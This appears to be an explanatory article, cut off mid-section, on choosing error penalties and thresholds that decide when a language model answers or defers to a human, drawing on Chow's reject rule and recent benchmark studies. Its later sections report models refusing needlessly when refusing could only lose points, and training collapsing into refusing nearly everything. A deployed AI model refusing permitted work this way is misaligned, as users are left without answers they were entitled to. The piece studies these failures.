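# Choosing the utility function that decides when a language system answers and when it defers to a human

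## The choice between answering and deferring

A system that classifies documents, grades essays or answers questions will sometimes be wrong, but many such systems can defer a case to a person. Which cases the system should handle itself depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with the trouble of asking someone. A utility function expresses that comparison by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The choice of numbers determines how much of the work the system does and how many mistakes it makes.

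The stakes are easy to see in Utah, where people have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service, Doctronic, since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. Utah officials waived the laws that normally keep AI programs away from prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers only medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state argues for the pilot on the grounds that renewals are repetitive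 work that slows clinics down.

A request to renew a prescription can end in several ways. The system may correctly renew it. It may renew a prescription that a careful clinician would have stopped, for example because the patient's kidney function has worsened since the last blood test. It may pass the request to a clinician, who spends a few minutes on it and usually gets it right. Or it may decline the request and nobody picks it up, so the patient runs out of pills.

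A policy is the rule that determines, for each case, whether the system answers. Abstention means that the system gives no answer, whether or not anyone else then handles the case. Deferral is a type of abstention in which the system passes the case to a human, who decides it at some cost and may make a mistake. One can therefore give an abstention a fixed value, while the value of a deferral depends on the human who decides the case.

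Two quantities describe how a policy performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that a system can nearly always raise its accuracy by answering only the cases it is surest of, but that it is useless in practice if it answers almost nothing, or if it answers almost everything and does so badly. In Utah, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, which puts coverage below 26%. That figure reflects more than the system's confidence, because the pilot requires physicians to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterward. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors, but agreement is not quite the same as accuracy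 on the cases the system answers, since it counts a mistake that the system and the doctor share as a success.

The last term is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L, the error penalty. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is correct. Answering then has an expected utility of

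p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p),

and abstaining has an expected utility of 0. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the best policy is to answer when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the confidence threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives the same threshold for language models. When the penalty L is 0, a wrong answer is no worse than deferring, so the threshold is 0 and the system should answer everything, however low its confidence. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.90. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t). Setting the threshold at 99% therefore treats one wrong answer as being as bad as 99 correct ones are good, which the person choosing the threshold may not have intended.

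A penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are the same thing on different scales. Suppose a correct answer has utility 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0. Adding L to each gives 1 + L, 0 and L, and changes no decision because every option gains the same amount. Dividing all three by 1 + L changes no decision either, and gives 1, 0 and L/(1 + L), which is t. So a test that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer has the same best policy as one that deducts nothing and gives 0.75 points for a blank. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. At t = 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 and a mistake subtracts 0.85. Answering is worth p − t on average, so the threshold is again t.

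C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints his 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel. Worn print made some characters ambiguous, and a machine could reject such a character and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection. Chow attached a loss to each error, each rejection and each correct reading, and described loss as "negative utility", possibly in dollars. Expected loss is lowest when the machine rejects every character whose most probable reading has a probability below a cutoff. The cutoff is the loss from an error minus the loss from a rejection, divided by the loss from an error minus the loss from a correct reading. If an error has a loss of L, a rejection 0 and a correct reading −1, the cutoff is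 L/(1 + L).

The 1970 paper uses different notation. Chow's t is the cost of a rejection, on a scale where an error has cost 1 and a correct reading has cost 0. The machine rejects when the top probability falls below 1 − t, so t is one minus the confidence threshold used here. Later work mostly follows Chow. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write the rejection cost as c and have the classifier answer when the top probability exceeds 1 − c. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.8, or an error penalty of 4.

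### Four rewards and one number

The scheme with +1, −L and 0 scores all abstentions alike, though their effects often differ. Withholding a harmful renewal protects the patient, while withholding a safe one makes the patient wait unnecessarily. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a separate reward for each of four outcomes: trusting a correct output, trusting a wrong one, withholding a correct one and withholding a wrong one.

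Trusting the output is better when its expected reward is higher:

p × R(trust, correct) + (1 − p) × R(trust, wrong) > p × R(withhold, correct) + (1 − p) × R(withhold, wrong).

Moving the terms in p to one side leaves two differences. Let G be the gain from trusting a correct output instead of withholding it, R(trust, correct) − R(withhold, correct). Let B be the gain from withholding a wrong output instead of trusting it, R(withhold, wrong) − R(trust, wrong). The condition becomes pG > (1 − p)B, and the threshold is

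t = B/(G + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio B/G, which plays the same role as L. Suppose someone scores a proper renewal at +10, a harmful one at −60, a needless delay at −5 and a justified refusal at 0 (the figures are invented). Then G is 15, B is 60, the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 0.80. Doubling all four scores doesn't change the threshold. Adding 100 to both outcomes in which the output was correct doesn't change it either, because G is the difference between those two scores.

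This makes choosing a utility function simpler than it looks, because the four rewards, each open to argument, affect the policy only through a single threshold. Whether the service is worth running still depends on the levels of all four rewards, so two people can agree on the threshold while one of them thinks the system should not be used at all.

### Eight cases

To see what the penalty does, suppose the system's best answers to eight requests have calibrated probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 of being correct. The expected number of errors is then the sum of 1 − p over the requests the system answers.

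| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Cases answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 1.80 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 87.5% | 1.20 | 17.1% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.15 | 5.0% |

The model and its knowledge are the same in every row. With one number changed, it goes from answering every question to answering fewer than half, and its error rate falls from more than one in five to one in twenty.

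Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 withdraws the answers at 0.85 and 0.80, which avoids 0.35 expected errors but gives up 1.65 expected correct answers. Chow's 1970 paper gives the general rule that, at a threshold of t, each further case withheld at the margin prevents 1 − t errors. Near a threshold of 0.75, withholding a hundred more cases prevents about 25 errors and loses about 75 correct answers. As the threshold rises, more correct answers are lost for each error prevented.

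A threshold also caps selective risk. Every case the system answers has an error probability below 1 − t, so the average over those cases is below 1 − t too. The cap is loose. At L = 3 it is 25%, while the selective risk for the five cases in the example is 10%. The penalty alone doesn't determine the actual error rate, which also depends on how many cases are easy.

### Adding the human

So far the alternative to answering has had a fixed value. When the system defers, a person takes over, and that person costs money and makes mistakes. Let C be the cost of an error, r the review cost (what it costs to have a human handle one deferred case) and h the probability that the human gets the case wrong. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it defers, the expected cost is r + hC. The system should defer when

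(1 − p)C > r + hC.

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the threshold for answering, t = 1 − h − r/C. If an error costs $100, a review costs $8 and the reviewer errs in 2% of cases, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.90, the same as for L = 9. In the eight-case example, the system answers three cases at a combined expected cost of $15 and defers five at $10 each, for a total of $65. The expected total would be $180 if it answered all eight and $80 if it deferred them all.

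The threshold depends on the reviewer as well as on the stakes. If the reviewer is tired or hurried and errs in 10% of cases, the threshold falls to 0.82, and the system should also answer the case at 0.85. If the reviewer's error rate is back at 2% but an error costs $1,000 instead of $100, the threshold rises to 0.972, and the system should answer only the case at 0.98. Anyone who picks a penalty without asking who will handle the deferred cases implicitly assumes values for h and r.

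The formula above assumes the same h for every case, which is convenient but often false. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule for a model that can hand a case to a second model that takes more compute. The best rule is to hand over a case when the second decision-maker's probability of being correct exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for asking. Learning to defer, a line of research in which the second decision-maker is an expert, uses nearly the same rule. If the second decision-maker is equally reliable on every case, the first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer. It is not enough when the second is a specialist that does well only on some kinds of case, or when the correct label is itself partly random, so that nobody could predict it well.

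In the example, the system is least sure of the case at 0.40. Deferring it is clearly right if the reviewer errs 2% of the time, but this case may be hard for anyone. If the reviewer would get it wrong 55% of the time, answering costs $60 on average and deferring costs $63, so the system should answer. A clinic would probably want neither outcome and would order a blood test, but that is a third option and needs its own utility.

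### What the rule takes for granted

The single threshold works only if all errors cost the same. Chow's 1957 paper recognized that they may not, noting that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. An asterisk in a sum of money is easy to notice. When errors differ in cost, p is not enough to decide, because the choice also depends on which mistake is likely. Suppose a handover costs $10. A renewal with a 5% chance of a $2,000 mistake has an expected cost of $100, and a renewal with a 15% chance of a $50 mistake has an expected cost of $7.50. The system should defer the first and answer the second, even though it is more confident about the first. Chow's general rule is to compute the expected loss of every available decision, including rejection, and take the smallest. This works, but it requires a cost for every kind of error instead of a single number.

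The costs also have to be on one scale. For checks this was easy, since a misread amount and a clerk's time can both be measured in dollars. A clinician's minutes and a patient's kidneys have no common unit, and the formula doesn't supply one. But it can be used to calculate the conversion that a threshold implies. If a clinic pays $8 for a review, its clinicians err 2% of the time and it sets the threshold at 0.95, it has implicitly priced a wrong renewal at about $267. That seems far too low for an error that puts someone in hospital, and perhaps too high for one that leaves a spare box of tablets in the cupboard.

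The probability p also has to be calibrated, at least where an error would change the decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, so with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

An overconfident system can easily follow the policy for a different utility function from the one a person chose. Suppose the system in the eight-case example always states half its true chance of error, so that it reports a 0.70 chance of being correct as 0.85 and a 0.60 chance as 0.80. Someone sets L = 3, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Seven cases now clear the threshold, when only five should. The system answers all seven, with 1.20 expected errors, which is the policy for L = 1. With a penalty of 3 per error, those seven answers are worth 5.8 − 3.6 = 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.0 for the five.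 The settings would not reveal the mismatch, because they would still show L = 3.

If overconfidence were known and regular, one could compensate by raising the threshold, but real errors in the probabilities are less regular. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Subramani and colleagues report that language models remain poorly calibrated even as they improve, and that they are often overconfident.

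Calibration is not sufficient either. Subramani and colleagues describe an estimator that assigns the average accuracy to every output, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which outputs to trust. In the eight-case example the average is 0.775. At L = 3, a system that assigns 0.775 to every case answers all eight, with 1.80 expected errors and an average score of 0.8 points instead of 3.0. At L = 9 it answers none. Changing the penalty can only make such a system answer every case or defer every case, so no choice of utility will make it answer the easy cases and defer the hard ones. The same paper proposes a metric, EURO, that compares systems across all error penalties and penalizes this kind of estimator.

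All of this assumes that the system, or software around it, applies the threshold to the probability. A language model that is given the threshold in its instructions and left to apply it may not do so correctly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the threshold at which one such model, Qwen 80B, was equally likely to answer or abstain. At a confidence of 80%, that threshold should be 80%, but it was about 67%. If told to answer only above 70%, the model would more often than not withhold an answer it was 80% confident in. In terms of penalties, at that confidence it was as likely to abstain at L = 2 as it should have been at L = 4. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) mentions a more extreme result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which abstained on 47% of items when the threshold was only 10%.

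## Factual questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers

The most direct way to give a language model a utility function is to write it into the question, much as an exam paper states how many marks are deducted for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed doing this in the benchmarks developers use to compare models, in their Nature paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They want to reduce hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that they attribute partly to how benchmarks are scored. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

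Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is a utility function with an error penalty of 0, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing factual errors earns 5 or 6.

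Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini is more accurate. But if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, then per 100 questions o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L. The scores are equal when L is about 0.08, so o4-mini ranks higher only if a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

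Scorers could start deducting points for errors, but they would have to decide how many. Kalai and colleagues point out that the true utility of a response is subjective and depends on context. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero satisfies that ranking, so the ranking allows any confidence threshold between 0 and 1.

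Their solution is the "open rubric", a question that comes with its own scoring rule. The rule can state either a penalty for errors or the equivalent credit for abstaining. They prefer to state the credit because it equals the confidence threshold, so the reader doesn't have to calculate it. Since the question sets the stakes, nobody has to guess how much an error would matter to a user, and the benchmark can measure whether the model answers or abstains accordingly.

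This leaves open who should set the penalty outside a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that questions without one are closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine doesn't add that a wrong answer loses 9 points. A company could state a penalty in the instructions that precede every conversation, but it would have to choose the number, and the same penalty would then apply to questions about acronyms and questions about doses.

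### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions it isn't confident about. Developers often report only accuracy.

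In February 2026 the researchers put the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (Their code documentation, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) In the closed-rubric condition the models saw only the question. Because the penalty couldn't affect these answers, the researchers collected them once and rescored them at each penalty. In the open-rubric condition the models were also told the reward for abstaining, which was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. These rewards correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

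They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the output is the first answer. Otherwise, it is "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question at the two lower penalties.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
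| with consistency check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with consistency check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with consistency check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with consistency check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is accuracy, and the difference between the first two columns is the error rate. For Grok 4, the consistency check cut errors from 47% of questions to 15%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 36%. A developer who judges changes by accuracy alone would therefore reject the check, even though it removes two thirds of the errors. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. This result is the paper's main argument for open rubrics.

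The result at a penalty of 0 is weaker support than it looks. Abstaining has no benefit at that penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column come from the second try, so they don't show that the original check no longer lowers accuracy.

Even without any check, stating the penalty at L = 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the consistency check did with the bare question. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction. It had left about a third of the bare questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that errors carried no penalty.

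With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

If A is the share of correct answers and E the share of errors, the score is A − L × E. It is negative exactly when the proportion correct among the answered questions, A/(A + E), is below the threshold, L/(1 + L). At L = 3, each model was supposed to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of its answers were right. With thousands of questions, a calibrated model that followed the rule would be very unlikely to get this result. Either the models were overconfident or they didn't apply the threshold to their confidence, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

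### RiskEval and the models' own confidence

One can tell them apart by asking for the model's confidence as well as its answer. Four researchers at the University of Southern California did this in RiskEval, a test described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, the word ABSTAIN earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. The corresponding thresholds run from 9% to 99%, but the prompt never mentioned a threshold. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

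The researchers worked out which decision would maximize each model's expected score on each question if its stated confidence were accurate. Policy consistency is the share of the model's decisions that match the best one. Regret is the expected score the model loses by deciding otherwise. Suppose a model states 70% confidence and answers at a penalty of 9. Its expected score is 0.70 − 9 × 0.30 = −2.0, and abstaining would have scored 0, so the regret is 2.0 points. Dividing by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, gives a normalized regret of 0.20, which is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold of 0.90.

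Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most of them. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because raising the penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct.

Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and fell sharply at 10 and above. The high values are not good evidence that the models were weighing the penalty, because when the threshold is low, a model that always answers will match the policy most of the time. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano on GPQA. At penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%, its average stated confidence was 68%, and its decisions matched the policy implied by its own confidence 0.5% of the time.

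Next, the researchers took the decision away from the model and counted its answer as an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows results for five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + L, so a score of −0.5 at a penalty of 10 means a loss of 5.5 points per question.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied outside |
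|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All ten models gained between 0.31 and 0.69 on HLE. That is a large improvement for one line of software, and it shows that the stated confidence contained information the models weren't using. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so never answering would still have been better. The stated confidence was often far too high. For GPT-4.1-mini, it differed from the actual accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. The researchers stress the gap between what the models report and what they do. The HLE results show both that gap and overconfidence, and an outside threshold corrects only the gap.

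Most answers on GSM8K were already right, so there was little to improve. The largest gain at high penalties was 0.019, and GPT-5-nano scored slightly worse with the outside threshold because it was underconfident on this dataset. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the internal estimate it acts on.

### Splitting the decision into steps

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar failure in older models and looked for the step at which it happens. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA under four payoff settings. Refusing scored 0 points in each setting.

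| Points if correct | Points if wrong | Error penalty L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

Every question had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. That is above the threshold in the last two settings, so a model should never refuse in those settings.

Telling the models the payoffs changed little. On GPQA with the harshest setting, the average score was −3.66 when the models weren't told the payoffs and −3.47 when they were. The models also refused some questions in the mild settings, where refusing could only lose points. Wu and colleagues then tried a case in which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could not raise the score, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

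The same models did much better when Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a plain gamble on four boxes with the same payoffs. In the extreme case, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. So they could do the arithmetic of the bet, but usually didn't while they were also working on an exam question. Some outputs correctly calculated that, at 95% confidence and a penalty of 8, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points. Others, at the same confidence, refused on the grounds that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

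This suggested a remedy called "prompt chaining", in which the model answers the question in one call, estimates the probability that the answer is right in a second, and uses that probability and the payoffs to decide whether to answer in a third. On GPQA in the harshest setting, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also needed the separate calls. With them, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

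None of these GPQA scores is above zero, so a model that always refused would again have won. Chaining also did harm in the mild settings by causing more needless refusals. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such settings, which is sound advice if the person setting up the system already knows the stakes are low.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the stated threshold, while the RiskEval researchers found that it barely changed. The models abstained too little in both experiments, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Part of the rise may also come from allowing abstention at all, because Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess at a penalty of 0, and the first increase from there also introduced the option to abstain. RiskEval allowed abstention at every penalty.

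That doesn't explain everything, and the two experiments differ in at least three other ways.

The first possible explanation is the choice of models. Kalai and colleagues used four of the largest models of early 2026, while RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper ones. But GPT-5-mini appears in both papers. In a side experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that it left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when the prompt contained only the question, and only 1.5% when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. The model can therefore change how often it abstains in response to a stated rule, yet in RiskEval it barely reacted to penalties as high as 100. Its size can't be the whole explanation.

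The tasks also differ. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, and a model that doesn't know the fact may have little to base an answer on. On a hard science problem, a model can usually reason its way to some answer, and the reasoning may make that answer look better founded than it is. The weak response that Wu and colleagues found on exam questions fits this explanation, though their models were also older.

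The wording of the prompt may also matter. RiskEval's prompt stated a penalty and told the model to "provide your best answer", which is an odd instruction when the model is free to abstain. A second version added that the model should use its confidence to decide and abstain if unsure, which made almost no difference. But that version kept the request for a best answer and still left the model to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues stated a reward for abstaining, which gives the threshold directly.

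The two framings are equivalent in theory, but models may respond to them differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, from November 2026, cites Zong and colleagues' I-CALM experiment, in which selective answering was far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. However, Kalai and colleagues also tried the penalty wording on a small scale and got similar scores, so this difference may not explain the disagreement.

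The most likely explanation is a mixture of task and wording, but nobody has yet cleanly separated their effects. Running GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with RiskEval's prompt, and on HLE with the open rubric, would help considerably.

Tests from the second half of 2026 confirm that wording greatly affects how often models decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI scores models by accuracy on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the share of questions that models declined when given only the question ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In August 2026 Epoch began to append an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says there is no penalty for being wrong. The average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction is in effect an open rubric with a penalty of 0, and it worked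 almost perfectly. Getting models to answer everything seems to be much easier than getting them to abstain by the right amount, because abstaining correctly requires a model to estimate its confidence well and compare it with the threshold.

Wording can also change how often a model abstains, even when the stakes stay the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment with open models that had to answer from evidence, some of it uninformative. When the evidence was uninformative, an earlier turn in which the assistant confidently stated an answer lowered abstention by 32 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for gpt-oss. A user who insisted on a claim raised it by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but hardly affected Gemma. Part of that rise may be an artifact, since the insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scoring counted "I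 can't confirm that" as an abstention. Still, these shifts are larger than any RiskEval found by raising the penalty a thousandfold. Anyone who sets a utility function through the prompt should expect the rest of the prompt to change the policy too.

### What longer reasoning is worth

The penalty also affects how much computation to use on a question. Suppose that further reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer for one case in the eight-case example from 0.70 to 0.80. With no penalty, this is worth 0.10 points. At L = 1 it is worth 0.20, because it adds correct answers and removes errors. At L = 9 it is worth nothing, because the system abstains at both probabilities. Raising the case at 0.92 to 0.98 is worth 0.06 points with no penalty and 0.60 at L = 9. A higher penalty shifts the value of extra reasoning from the doubtful cases to those near or above the threshold.

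In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) measured this with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition math problems. They made each model reason for a set length, from 500 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and used the probability it gave to its answer's tokens as its confidence. Software then withheld answers whose confidence fell below a cutoff of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. They scored the results with no penalty for a wrong answer ("Exam Odds"), a penalty of 1 ("Jeopardy Odds") and a penalty of 20 ("High-Stakes Odds"). The models were not given these payoffs.

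Longer reasoning made the models more confident in their correct answers, so more of them passed the cutoff. At the high cutoff, it sometimes lowered the accuracy of the answers given, but the models also answered more questions. A utility function includes both effects, while accuracy alone would make the extra reasoning look harmful in those cases.

The penalty also revealed a difference between the models that the usual accuracy figures do not show. The two improved about equally with longer reasoning under Exam Odds, but under Jeopardy Odds, with the cutoff at 0.95, R1-32B was well ahead at the larger budgets.

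The sample has only 30 problems, so a single wrong answer at High-Stakes Odds lowers the average score by two thirds of a point. The cutoff of 0.95 is right for a penalty of 20, but for a penalty of 1 the right cutoff would be 0.5 if the probabilities were calibrated. Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 0.95 is the best choice. Their utility function also leaves out computing time, so these scores don't penalize longer reasoning.

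### What a score of +1, 0 and −1 assumes

Some public leaderboards also use Jeopardy Odds. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention. Anthropic used the same rule in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, calling the result a "net score". Kalai and colleagues consider this rule better than plain accuracy but not appropriate everywhere.

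A rule that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a blank sets the threshold at 50% for every question. It therefore rewards a model for answering when it is 51% sure, whether the subject is a film or a drug interaction. It can also give very different models the same score. On 100 questions, a model that gets 60 right and 40 wrong scores 20, and so does one that gets 20 right and leaves 80 blank, though the first is clearly more useful for brainstorming. If each wrong answer loses three points instead of one, the first model scores −60 and the second still scores 20.

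The choice of penalty can matter even for the model with the best accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, a record when it came out in April 2026, and gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the rest. It therefore answered roughly 38% of all questions wrong, for a score of about +19 at a penalty of 1. The score falls to zero at a penalty of 1.5 and to about −57 at a penalty of 3. GPT-5.5 might abstain more if told about the higher penalty, so these figures describe its behavior under the test's own instructions, not the best it could do.

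If a human reviewer takes over the unanswered questions and errs in 2% of cases, a threshold of 50% is correct only if a review costs 48% as much as an error. For a clinic that pays $8 per review, a wrong prescription renewal would then have to cost about $17.

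## Training models with a penalty for wrong answers

Many models respond little to a penalty stated in the prompt, so several research groups have built the penalty into training instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and a parameter update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Like most benchmarks, such training usually gives no credit for abstaining. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

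GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and makes the responses with a positive result more likely. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a hard question: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The table shows each response's reward minus the average.

| Response | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
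|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.75 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| Wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1.25 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the update discourages them and abstentions equally. It encourages only correct guesses, so the model gradually stops abstaining. With a penalty of 1 or 3, the update encourages abstentions on this question.

An abstention earns 0, so the update encourages it exactly when the group's average reward is negative. The average is negative when the proportion of attempted answers that are correct is below the confidence threshold. Here two of the six answers (33%) were correct, which is below the 50% threshold for L = 1. On an easier question with six correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average at L = 1 would be 0.625 and the update would discourage the abstention. The model never has to state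 a confidence, but it does have to abstain sometimes during training, because the update can only strengthen responses that the model samples.

### Refusing everything and answering everything

Answering every case or answering none is sometimes the best policy for a given utility. In the eight-case example, it is best to answer all eight cases at any penalty below about 0.67 and none at any penalty above 49. Training can also lead to one of these extremes when the best policy is to answer only some of the cases.

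At L = 9, three of the eight cases are worth answering, but answering all eight would score −1.25 per case on average. A model that can't yet tell the cases apart scores better by answering all of them less often. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it less likely to answer the doubtful cases can also make it less likely to answer the easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it rarely samples the correct answers whose rewards would train it to answer again.

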